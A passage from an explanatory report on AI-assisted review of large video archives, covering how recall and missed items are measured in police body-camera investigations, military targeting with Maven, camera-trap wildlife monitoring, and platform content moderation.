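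The evidence for explanations is weaker. Six of the nine police participants welcomed them, but Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit on average across many experiments. Caruso and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment titled *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) showed people a text message about a possible cancer beside each mammogram and found that changing the message affected how well they detected cancers. A label such as OmniEye's "Boring" could discourage a reviewer from looking carefully, whereas "not flagged" only describes what the software did.

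### Shift length and distressing footage

Research on vigilance supports offering breaks, but it doesn't establish how many minutes someone can safely review archive video. A department can use seeded clips to find out. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80 to 70 percent, it would need about 290 seeded clips from the first half of shifts and 290 from the second. If one clip in 50 is seeded, an eight-hour shift of continuous viewing contains about 19, so six reviewers would collect enough in a working week. The department could then test shorter shifts in the same way.

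Filtering can also make reviewers see distressing material more often. If the 1,000 relevant clips all show violence, someone watching the whole archive would see one about every eight hours, while someone watching only the flagged clips would see one about every 12 minutes, or 41 in an eight-hour shift. Adding the 1,320 seeded clips would raise that to one every five minutes if they were equally violent. Milder seeded clips would be less distressing but would probably do less to help reviewers notice the violent ones.

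Limiting hours alone is therefore a poor way to control exposure. A limit of 20 violent clips a day would stop a reviewer after about four hours of flagged footage, leaving the rest of the day for other work. This would spread out the exposure without reducing the total. A team could reduce the total by grouping the ten clips of a single struggle so that only one person has to watch them. Still images and muted sound might also make the work easier to bear, although a still can miss the event and the sound may be important evidence.

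None of the experiments described here measured distress, so they can't show whether these limits protect reviewers or how low a limit should be. Managers have good reason to let reviewers stop, swap tasks or decline certain footage before such evidence exists. The catch rate on seeded clips can't replace asking reviewers how they are, because someone can keep finding violent clips while the work is harming them.

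## Case reports from human rights work and police oversight

In the experiments, researchers had chosen or checked the relevant items beforehand. Investigators usually start with unlabelled footage and only a rough idea of what it contains. Published accounts show how investigators divide the search between people and models when the result matters to a court or prosecutor.

### The police raid in Rio de Janeiro

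Human Rights Watch was already investigating the raid of 28 October 2025 when officials gave it the case files. Its *Machine-Enabled Forensics* (2026), by the research technologist Damir Khairat, describes nearly 2 terabytes of material that arrived between March and June 2026. The material included 8,800 pages of documents and about 4,400 hours of body-camera footage, although the figure in the accompanying video is nearly 4,000 hours. Even if the footage filled all 2 terabytes, it would average only about 1 megabit a second. That is a fifth of the rate used earlier to convert a petabyte into hours, so file size alone is a poor guide to how long an archive takes to watch.

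The organisation's software synchronised the officers' recordings and mapped each officer's location, so researchers could view the operation as one event instead of opening thousands of separate files. Models scanned the footage for gunshots and for signs that officers had tampered with their cameras.

The researchers trained one model to detect when a lens was covered while the camera kept recording. In one such recording, an officer stands in an alley as colleagues pass, then covers his camera. Someone warns that "the team has a camera". Prosecutors later charged the officer with camera tampering.

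The software initially missed a different kind of obstruction, in which the lens was uncovered and the camera was still capturing a picture. In one recording, an officer struggles to pick the lock on someone's front door. Once the door is open, he takes off his camera and leaves it running for over an hour, presumably while he is inside. The researchers then trained a second model to find "stale scenes", in which the picture stays the same for a long time. They documented more than 250 obstructions in total.

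Correio Braziliense's *1 ano da chacina com 122 mortos no Rio* (2026) reports that, in the organisation's full investigation, researchers found that 132 officers from front-line units had obstructed or removed their cameras in 278 episodes. They classed 146 of these as suspected deliberate tampering. In others, including some where officers left cameras in vehicles, they couldn't establish intent. A model can detect a dark or motionless picture, but someone has to watch the surrounding footage to judge whether an officer covered the lens on purpose or was lying against a wall under fire.

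Human Rights Watch's announcement of the findings doesn't say how many false alarms researchers rejected in their manual review, or estimate how many obstructions the models missed. Some kinds of obstruction would be hard for either model to find. Footage from a camera tilted towards the ground is neither dark nor still while the officer walks, and a camera left in a moving vehicle may record changing scenery.

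The state prosecutors' work could provide a check on the models. They had already found accused officers trying to cover lenses, change the recording angle and turn cameras off (Agência Brasil, 2025), and they were still reviewing the footage. In June 2026 they assessed 51 members of the Special Police Operations Battalion (BOPE), an elite unit. According to Correio Braziliense, they found that 17 percent had removed their cameras and that at least 7.8 percent of the records showed signs of obstructed lenses. If the prosecutors compiled their list of episodes independently of the models, the share that the models also flagged would give a rough estimate of recall, like the comparison between two doctors' readings of a capsule video.

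Long obstructions are also quick to audit. One still every ten minutes from 4,400 hours of footage comes to 26,400 stills, which a person could review in under 15 hours at two seconds each. Any obstruction lasting ten minutes or more would appear in at least one still. A camera left on a table for an hour would produce about six nearly identical stills in a row.

### Gunfire and missing footage

Human Rights Watch combined the gunshot and obstruction results and found that, on cameras worn by front-line units, 36 percent of the clusters of gunshots occurred while the camera was obstructed. It also found that tampering consistently happened during arrests, shootouts and entries into homes.

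Judging how closely obstruction followed the shooting also requires knowing the share of all recording time that was obstructed. If that share were 10 percent, obstruction would be far more common during gunfire than at other times, but if it were 36 percent, obstruction would be equally common at both. Errors by the models could also make the 36 percent figure too high or too low. For instance, a hand or jacket over the camera may muffle its microphone, causing the gunshot model to miss more shots on obstructed cameras. The true figure would then be higher than 36 percent.

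The organisation's statement that no killing appears in the footage is a different sort of claim, because it depends on the search having missed nothing. Much of the support for it comes from the times at which the recordings stop. Only about 23 percent of the 2,500 officers wore cameras. Correio Braziliense reports that researchers examined footage from 305 front-line officers and found that 55 percent had interruptions or significant gaps by around midday. None of the recordings from 49 BOPE officers showed their actions after 12:11 p.m., and most of the deaths happened later, in a forested area where BOPE was deployed. Anyone with access to the footage can check when those 49 officers' recordings end, without relying on a model's recall over 4,400 hours. A killing elsewhere, or earlier in the day, would be harder to rule out.

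A model cannot score footage that was never recorded, so the explanation for the gaps had to come from other evidence. The authorities blamed flat batteries for some of the gaps. Researchers found that officers had drained the batteries by leaving cameras running before the operation. Police rules require a charge of at least 95 percent and spare batteries for shifts over 12 hours. BOPE commanders acknowledged in testimony that the unit owned 14 spare batteries and had taken none.

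By the anniversary of the raid, prosecutors had charged 19 officers, according to the organisation's figures in ABC Color's *Un año después, la acción policial más letal de Brasil* (2026). The charges included trespass, theft and camera tampering, but no officer was charged with unlawful use of force. Prosecutors brought some of the tampering cases in 2025, months before Human Rights Watch received the footage, so its models did not contribute to those cases.

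### Police stops in New York

In 2013 a federal court found that the New York Police Department's stop-and-frisk practices violated the Constitution and appointed an independent monitor. The court later approved two studies of body-camera footage. *The Study*, by Voigt, Camp and colleagues, describes the one that used AI. New York law sorts police encounters into four levels, and a Level 3 stop requires reasonable suspicion. The researchers wanted to know whether officers' words revealed Level 3 stops that the officers had recorded as lower-level encounters.

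They used three sets of encounters:

| Encounters | Dates | How the researchers obtained them |
|---|---|---|
| 1,702 | March to May 2022 | From a companion study in which retired state judges assessed footage |
| 1,156 | 2022 to 2024 | From the monitor's quarterly audits of encounters recorded as Level 2 |
| 1,770, in 3,695 videos | 2023 | From stop reports in which officers documented asking for consent to a search |

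Software first transcribed the audio. *AI for Research* explains that the researchers then trained models on transcripts that the judges or the monitor's team had already classified. One type of model counts words and short phrases, so researchers can see which terms drove a prediction, and its probabilities are well enough calibrated to use in an audit. The other type, a large language model with extra training on the transcripts, can pick up subtler patterns, but it's harder to see why it reaches a result. The researchers tested both by cross-validation, repeatedly training a model on part of the data and testing it on the rest.

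The University of Michigan's *AI analysis of police body-camera footage raises Constitutional concerns, racial disparities* (2026) reports that the models identified stops with more than 80 percent accuracy and underdocumented stops with more than 70 percent. The models' accuracy in separating Level 3 stops from lower-level encounters ranged from about 72 to 91 percent. In the monitor's sample, 18.7 percent of encounters were undocumented stops, so a program that never flagged one would have been right 81 percent of the time. This makes the ranking results more informative than accuracy.

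Among the 300 recordings that the model ranked highest, 36.3 percent contained an undocumented stop, nearly twice the rate in a random sample. Applying these percentages to all 1,156 encounters gives about 216 undocumented stops, 109 of them in the top 300. A reviewer who watched only the top 300 would have missed the other 107, an elusion rate of 12.5 percent among the remaining 856 encounters. Recall was therefore about 50 percent for a quarter of the viewing. The researchers could measure this because the monitor's team had already judged the whole sample. As with OmniEye in Rochester, the scores are good enough to set the viewing order but too weak to justify leaving recordings unwatched.

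The department records millions of investigative encounters a year, but the monitor's quarterly audits and the department's own compliance meetings review only a few hundred videos. The 300 highest-ranked recordings from a pool that large might contain an even higher share of undocumented stops, but they would still be a tiny fraction of the total.

If the monitor switched entirely to targeted review, it would also lose its estimate of how common undocumented stops are. Reviewers would see a rate of 36.3 percent when the true rate was 18.7 percent. If the rate they saw fell the next year, nobody could tell whether officers had improved or the model had become worse at finding undocumented stops. The monitor could avoid this by choosing 150 of its 300 recordings at random and using the other 150 reviews for the recordings with the highest scores. The margin of error on the overall rate would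 grow from about 4 percentage points with 300 random recordings to about 6 with 150.

### What the New York transcripts contained

The study also examined how officers asked for permission to search people. The word "consent" appeared in less than 13 percent of the consent-search encounters. Officers often asked vaguer questions, such as "Do you mind if I check?" They used commands and indirect requests more often with Black and Hispanic people. Nicholas Camp, one of the researchers, told the University of Michigan that these patterns raise questions about whether some people understood that they could refuse.

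Software can count how often a word occurs in 3,695 videos far faster than people can. But the count covers only search requests that officers documented and the researchers could match to footage. A search that an officer carried out without asking and never documented would not be in the sample.

A model that works only from speech will also have trouble with encounters in which little is said. An officer can stop someone by standing in a doorway or taking hold of an arm, and the transcript may not show either. If officers learn which phrases raise a recording's score, they could avoid those phrases without changing what they do. Some of the random reviews should therefore use the video as well as the audio.

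Voigt, Camp and colleagues, in *What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?*, propose that supervisors use the scores to choose which recordings experts watch, and they describe the method as a complement to human review. They also report applying the approach in two large Californian cities to more than 1.3 million videos, or over 300,000 hours, which would take one person about 167 working years to watch. The New York results come from much smaller samples, and a model trained on New York's legal categories would need new labels before use under another state's rules.

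### Traffic stops in Siskiyou County

Asian American residents of Siskiyou County, in northern California, had complained for years that sheriff's deputies targeted them. In 2021, 28 percent of the drivers deputies stopped were Asian American, though Asian people make up about 2 percent of the county's adults. Residents filed a class action in 2022. Three years later, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California, which was helping bring the case, received a hard drive with about 6,500 body-camera videos.

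The ACLU didn't have the computing capacity to search the body-worn camera recordings. In *How Processing Body-Worn Camera Footage Led to Reform on Traffic Stops*, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group describes how it transcribed them in bulk. Tarak Shah, a data scientist at the group, then helped the legal team find specific stops to examine. In December 2025 the parties reached a partial settlement that restricts vehicle stops and provides for a court-appointed monitor.

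The title credits processing the footage with leading to reform, which is plausible but hard to establish. The plaintiffs already had the statistics on stops and searches, and HRDAG doesn't say how many useful stops the transcripts uncovered or what the lawyers would have found without them. Transcription at least let the lawyers search a collection they otherwise couldn't have used.

The group is now working with students at the University of San Francisco on models meant to measure how long each stop lasted and determine whether the deputy turned the camera on at the beginning, explained the reason for the stop, and offered an interpreter. A transcription error could make it look as if a deputy who gave the explanation or offered an interpreter had not done so. If the camera started late, the deputy may have given the explanation before the recording began. A person should listen to the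 audio before anyone counts a stop as a violation because the explanation or offer seems to be missing.

Shah hopes to analyse the video images too. In some places, software writes police reports from body-camera transcripts, and officers who know this sometimes narrate events for the recording. Analysing the images could let investigators compare what officers said with what the camera showed.

### Mtriage and the search for weapons in online video

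People used similar methods before vision-language models. *Objects of violence* (Kermode, Akturk and colleagues, 2020) describes Mtriage, open-source software built by Forensic Architecture, a research group that investigates human rights violations. Mtriage downloads videos from public platforms, extracts one frame per second of video, and uses a model to estimate how likely each frame is to show a chosen object.

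One target was the Triple-Chaser, a tear gas grenade made by Safariland. Exports of tear gas from the United States often become public only when someone photographs a used canister. A trained researcher spent a week searching online and found 173 images of the grenade. That is very few for training a model, so the team built a digital copy of the grenade and generated thousands of artificial pictures with different markings, dirt and lighting. Adding these pictures improved the models. Mtriage took a couple of hours to scan the sources the researcher had searched.

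The team also used Mtriage to look for tanks in videos of the 2014 battle of Ilovaisk in Ukraine. An expert on the region had already spent three weeks full-time collecting 37 videos that he judged relevant. Mtriage retrieved about 600 videos with three or four search terms and processed them in about four hours. The expert then went through the ranked list and found two important new videos in under 20 minutes.

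The 600 and the 37 can't be compared, because the first is the number of videos that matched some search terms and the second is the number that an expert watched and considered relevant. The two new videos are better evidence, since the expert had missed them in three weeks of work. But he brought what he had learned in those three weeks to the second search, and someone new to the subject might not have recognised the videos' importance. Knowing how many of his 37 videos appeared among the 600, and how high they ranked, would give a rough estimate of recall.

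Mtriage sorted the Ilovaisk videos by the proportion of frames that seemed to show a tank. This order favours footage of a long column of tanks over a ten-minute video in which one tank crosses the street for three seconds. Reviewers normally start at the top of such a list and stop when the predictions no longer seem accurate, but research on stopping rules shows that a run of irrelevant results is weak evidence that nothing relevant remains. Kermode and colleagues caution that two cases can't replace a larger study, and suggest testing how investigators work with the tool instead of measuring only the model's accuracy.

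### Changing the target during a search

In each of these cases, people decided what to look for, software proposed recordings, and people checked them. In Rio, the checking also changed the target. The researchers wanted to find every camera that failed to record what its wearer was doing, and a covered lens was a reasonable proxy until they found the officer who left his camera running. In Siskiyou, the target changed because the work moved from proving a pattern of stops to monitoring whether deputies follow new rules.

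New York's researchers had less freedom because the law defines a stop. But the legal definition doesn't specify which words matter, so the model had to learn from examples that experts had labelled. If the court or the monitor later interpreted the definition differently, the experts would have to relabel those examples before anyone retrained the model.

When the target changes, someone has to run the revised model on the whole archive and reconsider clips that reviewers rejected under the earlier definition. This is feasible for an archive the size of Rio's. At the speed of the model that Cavasin and colleagues rated highest, one machine could process 4,400 hours of footage in 27 days, answering one yes-or-no question about each second, and ten machines could do it in under three days. One machine would need years to process a petabyte.

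An audit done before the team changed its definition of a relevant clip doesn't measure recall under the new definition. Suppose a team had found 95 percent of covered lenses, then decided to count unattended cameras too. If there were as many unattended cameras as covered lenses and the model had flagged none of them, recall under the new definition would be 47.5 percent.

Changing a target after seeing some results can also bias comparisons. Human Rights Watch found most of the tampering on cameras worn by front-line units. That comparison is fair if researchers ran both models on all 527 officers' recordings and checked them equally thoroughly. If a team used a new model only on units it already suspected, those units would look worse partly because the team had searched their footage more thoroughly. Others can check for this bias if the team keeps a dated record of each target definition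 and the footage searched using it.

The researchers discovered the gap in their first model because they happened on a recording it hadn't flagged. A team can make such discoveries more likely by setting aside time to watch random unflagged footage. Watching 2,400 separately drawn 30-second clips takes 20 hours and gives a 91 percent chance of seeing at least one example of anything that fills 0.1 percent of that footage. In an archive the size of Rio's, 0.1 percent is about 4.4 hours, which a handful of cameras left running on tables could produce. The reviewer should look for anything relevant to the investigation, since a checklist based on the current models may lead them to overlook the same things the models miss.

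### Misses and failures that go unreported

The recording of the officer at the door is evidence even if the search that found it missed other relevant footage. A count such as 278 obstructions, however, is only a minimum, because the search may have missed some even if people confirmed every episode it found. Of these cases, only the New York study provides enough figures to calculate recall.

Published cases are probably more successful than typical ones. The people who built or ran the tools wrote most of these accounts, and an organisation that spends months on a model and finds nothing useful has little reason to announce it. Failures are probably fairly common, since even the best models in the Princeton tests got basic details of police footage wrong in about a quarter of one-minute clips. The account of the unattended camera is valuable partly because investigators rarely publish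 examples of what their software missed.

The reports also lack a comparison with the same people working without the software. In Rio, watching everything was realistic, since ten people working full-time could have viewed all 4,400 hours in about three months, though this would have been expensive and exposed them to distressing footage. They would have missed some obstructions through fatigue, but they might have noticed the unattended camera without anyone having to train a second model. Having two people watch even 5 percent of the recordings in full, or 220 hours, would have shown how the models compared with human viewers.

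Most of the Rio footage is sealed as evidence, so outside researchers can't run their own models on it or draw an audit sample. Unless the court releases the recordings, only the organisations that already have access can find out how many obstructions the search missed.

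## Long-running use in military intelligence, wildlife monitoring and content moderation

Armed forces, ecologists and online platforms sort new footage every day for years, so they have more chances to learn what their software misses than an investigator who searches an archive for a single case.

| | Project Maven | Wildlife cameras | Online platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software does alone | Marks objects and proposes targets | Sets aside pictures in which it finds no animal | Removes spam, copies of banned videos and some other clear cases |
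| What people check | Analysts judge the marked objects, and officers approve targets | Ecologists identify the animals in the remaining pictures | Reviewers judge most other flagged videos |
| How they measure misses | Officials publish no regular figure | They compare the software with human labels | Reviewers judge a sample of what users watched |

### Maven's move from finding objects to proposing targets

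Maven's first algorithms marked objects in drone video, and analysts decided what each object was and whether it mattered. People had labelled about 150,000 images to train the software by December 2017, when analysts supporting missions against the Islamic State began using it.

The current version, the Maven Smart System, is made by the software company Palantir and does much more. *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) uses Palantir's demonstrations to describe a platform with more than 150 data sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Yellow boxes mark potential targets, and blue boxes mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. Another tool suggests weapons for each target.

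Errors are more serious in choosing a target than in finding an object. A wrong flag in a video search wastes a little of an analyst's time, but one that leads an officer to approve a strike can kill people, so precision matters at least as much as recall in targeting. Targeting also depends on facts that the video may not show. An analyst can often see that a vehicle is a truck, but whether forces may lawfully attack it depends on who is using it and who is nearby.

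### What officials and the press report about Maven

On 9 March 2026 the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, wrote to Pentagon leaders that Maven would become a program of record, which brings stable long-term funding. He expected this to take effect by the end of September, according to a Reuters report carried in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). His letter also moved oversight of Maven from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, to the Pentagon's AI office.

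Palantir maintains that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. That describes who has authority, but not how long those people spend on each target, what evidence they see or how often they reject a suggestion. In September 2025, the imagery agency's director announced that Maven would start sending commanders fully machine-generated intelligence by June 2026. People may first check such intelligence only when they decide whether to act on it.

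Officials have mostly described how widely the military uses Maven. A Pentagon official put the number of users at more than 100,000, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps expanded its licences on 1 October. Many of these users may never look at drone video. Maven now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief says in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" other data-analysis systems.

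User counts also vary widely. In March 2026 Tom's Hardware put the number of active users at just over 20,000, a fifth of the figure officials gave six months later. Maven may have grown that fast, or the two figures may count different things. In 2024 the US command for the Middle East had about 13,000 Maven accounts, but only about 2,500 people logged in at least a few times a week.

Press accounts focus on speed. Tom's Hardware repeats reports that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, and that about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the output of a 2,000-person team from the Iraq war. The two figures come from different settings, but if 20 people divided 1,000 recommendations an hour among themselves, each person would have 72 seconds per recommendation. A senior targeting officer estimated in 2024 that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with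 Maven and 30 without it, or 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes.

None of these figures shows how many objects the software missed or how many wrong suggestions people approved. Officers may be faster because Maven gathers the evidence for them, or because they check less of it. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the machine's suggestion was wrong, so an approval step alone is weak evidence that people catch the software's errors. The share of suggestions that officers reject, and how often they catch planted errors in exercises, would be much more informative than a count of users.

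Any such test would also need repeating when the software changes. Newsmax reports that Maven used Anthropic's Claude model, and that the Pentagon had recently declared the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon gave the armed forces six months to stop using Anthropic's products, and Palantir has since turned to other developers' models.

### How MegaDetector removes empty pictures

Ecologists leave motion-triggered cameras, known as camera traps, in the field for months. Moving plants and changing light can also trigger them, so most of what they record may contain no animals. *GreenCrossingAI* (2025) reports that one project has collected about a million photos and videos from 20 to 35 cameras since 2021, and that about 40,000 of them, or 4 percent, contain animals.

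Many wildlife monitoring projects use MegaDetector, a model that Microsoft researchers developed to find animals, people and vehicles. It draws a box around each one and gives the box a confidence score. The ecologist chooses a threshold, and the software sets aside every picture that has no box scoring above it. MegaDetector doesn't name the species, so a person or a second model has to identify the animals in the remaining pictures.

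The boxes also help the second model. *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (2024) found that species classifiers did considerably better on pictures cropped to the animal. Classifiers shrink each picture to a fixed size, so cropping first preserves more of the animal's detail. Cropping also improved results at new locations, presumably because a classifier given little background can't learn to associate a species with a particular tree.

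Newer versions are not always better for a given project. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) used v1000 Redwood because of its reported gain in accuracy over v5a. Microsoft's own v6 did less well on the researchers' internal test.

Researchers ran an early version on 4.8 million pictures from the Idaho Department of Fish and Game. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (2019) reports that 16 machines, each with one graphics card, finished in under three days. The department's project owner estimated that people no longer had to review about 80 percent of the pictures. At two seconds a picture, that would save about 2,100 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

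The 80 percent is an estimate of labour saved and doesn't measure recall. The saving was large mainly because many of the pictures were empty. The researchers found some encouraging signs about misses, since the detector worked well on snowy scenes absent from its training and found animals in dark pictures that reviewers would have overlooked without brightening them. It also mistook branches and rocks for animals.

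### How many animals a detector misses at a new site

*A deep active learning system for species identification and counting* (2019) gives a full count of a detector's errors at a site that was not in its training data. The researchers ran a general animal detector on 3.2 million labelled pictures from Snapshot Serengeti, a camera-trap project in Tanzania. They counted a picture as containing an animal only if the detector's confidence was above 90 percent.

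| | Detector found an animal | Detector found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as containing an animal | 714,276 | 133,769 | 848,045 |
| Labelled as empty | 131,288 | 2,219,404 | 2,350,692 |

Recall and precision were both 84 percent. Filtering this way would remove nearly three-quarters of the pictures from human review, but about one in 18 of the removed pictures was labelled as containing an animal.

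An earlier model trained on Serengeti pictures had a recall of 96 percent, so the share of animals it missed was about a quarter of the general detector's. But it needed 1.6 million labelled pictures from the site, while the general detector needed none. The comparison dates from 2019, and the researchers expected the general detector to improve with more varied training data. The gap still shows why an ecologist should measure recall at a new site instead of relying on a figure from an old one.

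Some of the apparent misses may be errors in the labels. Many cameras take several pictures in quick succession, and *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* found that people often give the whole burst one species label even if the animal appears in only one or two frames. A detector that correctly marks the other frames as empty is then scored as having missed an animal. If the Serengeti labels contain such errors, the detector's true recall was higher than 84 percent.

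Bursts also make missing one picture less serious. *GreenCrossingAI* reports 8,295 separate animal visits, with about five files per visit. The project team compared MegaDetector's results on 10,000 images with earlier human labels, and a student independently verified them. The team concluded that very few animals went undetected because at least one frame in a sequence usually contained a correct detection.

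Recall per visit is probably well above recall per picture, because a detector can miss the animal in some frames and still find it in another. If its errors were independent, a detector with 84 percent recall per picture would miss all five frames of a visit only about once in 10,000 visits. The actual miss rate is higher because an animal that is small, distant or half-hidden in one frame is often just as hard to see in the next.

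### When missed animals change an ecological conclusion

The Serengeti detector flagged 845,564 pictures, only 0.3 percent fewer than the number labelled as containing animals, because its wrong flags almost cancelled out its misses. An ecologist who needed only the total would have been nearly right by luck. With known error rates, the correction doesn't depend on luck:

estimated pictures with animals = flagged pictures × precision / recall

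Other questions are even less sensitive to misses. Suppose an ecologist wants to know which sites a species uses, and a camera photographs it on 30 percent of nights at the sites where it lives. If a detector finds it on 84 percent of those nights, the nightly chance of recording it falls to 25 percent. Over ten nights, the share of occupied sites with at least one record falls only from 97 to 95 percent. Ecologists can also use repeated nights to estimate how often they fail to record a species that is present, including when the detector misses it.

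Missed animals become a problem when recall differs between the things an ecologist wants to compare. If two sites have the same number of animals, but recall is 96 percent at one and 84 percent at the other, the second will seem to have 12 percent fewer. An ecologist could mistake this difference for the effect of a road or a hunting season. The same can happen when comparing large and small species, or summer and winter.

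Measuring recall at each site takes a few hours. About 200 pictures with animals would be enough to estimate it to within roughly five percentage points. In *GreenCrossingAI*, 4 percent of pictures contain animals, so at that rate someone would have to look through about 5,000 pictures to find 200, which takes just under three hours at two seconds each. Recall is still hard to measure for very rare species, because a site may have fewer than 200 pictures of them.

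### What YouTube's software removes and what people review

YouTube's software scans each video when a user tries to publish it. According to YouTube's enforcement FAQs, the software automatically removes spam and new copies of videos that reviewers have already banned. It generally sends other suspicious videos to trained reviewers, unless it identifies a violation with high confidence. When users report a video, a person reviews it before YouTube acts.

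Between April and June 2026 YouTube removed 11.15 million videos for breaking its rules, according to Business Standard's *India leads the world in YouTube video takedowns, ahead of the US* (2026). Software was the first to detect about 11 million of them. The rest were first reported by users (123,855), outside organisations (30,400) and a government agency (1). YouTube took down another 86.68 million videos because it closed the channels that had posted them.

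Software therefore made the first detection in nearly 99 percent of individual removals. That share would be the same whether the software and users had together missed a thousand prohibited videos or ten million, so it doesn't measure recall. The number of videos that both users and the software flagged would allow a rough estimate of the total number of prohibited videos, as in the comparison of two doctors' readings of a capsule video. Counts of who detected each video first don't include that number.

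### Estimating missed videos from a sample of views

YouTube can also estimate what it failed to catch in time from its sampled base rate for views, described earlier, which it calls the *violative view rate*. Google reports this rate each quarter as a 95 percent confidence interval. It was 0.63 to 0.72 percent at the end of 2017 and 0.08 to 0.09 percent at the end of 2024, or eight to nine views in every 10,000. If YouTube used a simple random sample, reviewers would need to judge very roughly a million views to get an interval as narrow as the 2024 one.

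Sampling views instead of videos concentrates the effort on material that people see. According to an earlier quarterly report from Google, 55 percent of the 9.46 million videos that YouTube removed had no views, and another 25 percent had ten or fewer. Only 1.27 percent had more than 10,000 views, but those videos, about 120,000 in all, had at least 1.2 billion views between them.

The rate includes views of videos that YouTube later removed as well as those it never caught, so it isn't an elusion rate. It excludes spam, and it excludes live broadcasts unless they later become ordinary videos. The interval covers only sampling error and, as YouTube acknowledges, not mistakes by the people who judge the sample. Those mistakes may matter more than sampling error when the interval is this narrow.

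### Appeals and wrongful removals

Appeals give platforms evidence of wrongful removals. A YouTube user has 30 days to challenge a removal, and a senior reviewer who didn't make the original decision then judges the video, according to Google. Appeals can't reveal prohibited videos that the software missed, because nobody receives a notice about them.

YouTube's moderation in spring 2020 shows how much human review can matter. When the pandemic kept many reviewers away, the company let its software remove more videos without review. In a republished Verge report, the company says it chose to risk removing too much rather than too little. The table gives the results from Bug's *YouTube uklonio najviše sadržaja dosad kada su posao većinom preuzeli ljudski moderatori*, a Croatian article that includes the appeal figures but mistakenly swaps the roles of people and software.

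| 2020 | Appeals | Videos reinstated | Reinstated as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 166,000 | 41,000 | 25% |
| April to June | 325,000 | 160,000 | 49% |

YouTube removed over 11.4 million videos in the second of these quarters, up from just under 9 million in the same quarter of 2019. Reinstatements rose far more sharply, nearly quadrupling in three months. The most likely explanation is that reviewers had been stopping many wrongful removals, although some reinstatements concern removals from an earlier quarter and users may have become more willing to appeal. Reinstatements had fallen to 26,483 by July to September 2023, a figure YouTube corrected from 31,183 after finding errors in its reporting system.

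Meta now publishes an estimate of precision, which doesn't depend on who appeals. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so about one removal in 12 was a mistake. Meta also reported that in late 2025 it had wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of everything people posted, or fewer than 100 million of every 100 billion posts. This error rate is much lower because its denominator includes all the posts Meta left alone.

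### Platforms that grade themselves

When YouTube first released its violative view rate in 2021, NZ Herald objected that the company wrote the rules, trained the reviewers who judged the sample and published the result. If YouTube classed fewer videos as violations, the rate could fall without any change in what people watched. No independent auditor had checked the data, although the company didn't rule out a later audit.

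Changes in labelling affect such figures. Meta's comparable measure, *prevalence*, is the share of views that go to prohibited posts. For nudity and sexual activity on Instagram, it rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the rise to better training and procedures for reviewers. If that is right, the earlier figure left out about a third of the prohibited views that reviewers would have counted under the new procedures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) describes a similar increase for violent content after reviewers learned to label it more accurately.

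Rule changes have the same effect. YouTube says stricter rules on gambling videos slightly raised its view rate in early 2025. These examples support the critics' point that the figures depend on the platform's judgment. But each time, the company published a change that made it look worse, which is some evidence that the companies aren't deliberately making their figures look good. YouTube's rate has also fallen nearly eightfold since 2017, far more than the changes Meta attributes to labelling, so at least part of the fall is probably real.

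Independence may soon get harder to maintain. San Jose Inside's *Meta Reveals Plan to Replace Human Moderators With AI* reports that Meta plans to expand its use of AI for enforcement over the next few years. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* describes a test in which AI caught more than twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as people did and made over 60 percent fewer mistakes. Catching twice as much could mean that recall rose from 10 to 20 percent or from 45 to 90 percent.

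Meta will also use AI to help measure prevalence, starting with the reports after its March 2026 edition. If the AI that labels the sample resembles the AI that removes posts, both may miss the same violations, and measured prevalence would fall as the software got worse at recognising them. People outside the company could check for this by judging part of the same sample without seeing the AI's answers.

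### Why tolerance for misses differs

An ecologist whose software has a measured recall of 84 percent can divide the number of animal pictures it finds by 0.84 to get a sound estimate of the total. The same correction doesn't help an intelligence analyst find a single missile launcher, because knowing that the software has a 16 percent chance of missing the launcher doesn't show where it is.

The analyst, like an investigator looking for one decisive clip, needs other intelligence to narrow the search to little enough footage for people to watch in full. An ecologist rarely needs to do this for a common species, but might for the first sighting of an animal that people thought had disappeared from the area.

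Platforms have both problems. Sampling is a reasonable way to track how much prohibited video people usually see, but it can miss a small number of very harmful items. The Straits Times' *Meta ran over 300 ads with suspected AI child abuse, NGO says* (2026) reports that the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found more than 300 such advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. They reached over 29,000 people, or about one in 100,000 of Meta's more than 3 billion users. A random sample of a million views would probably contain none of these advertisements.

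Meta had removed about half of the advertisements by 1 September and took down the rest after the group shared its findings. In the first half of the year, the company acted on 33.2 million items of child sexual exploitation worldwide and found over 97 percent of them before anyone reported them, according to The Tribune's *Meta acted on 5.3 mn pieces of child exploitation content* (2026). Both reports can be accurate, because the 97 percent covers only material that Meta eventually acted on. The watchdog found the advertisements by searching specifically for that kind of material. Meta has since added its own searches for items that earlier systems missed and an AI agent that tests its defences for weaknesses.

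## Rules, records and the right to challenge a result

Months after a search, someone may ask why it missed a clip or why it led to an accusation. The organisation can answer only if it kept a record of the search and, in most cases, the clip itself.

### What to keep

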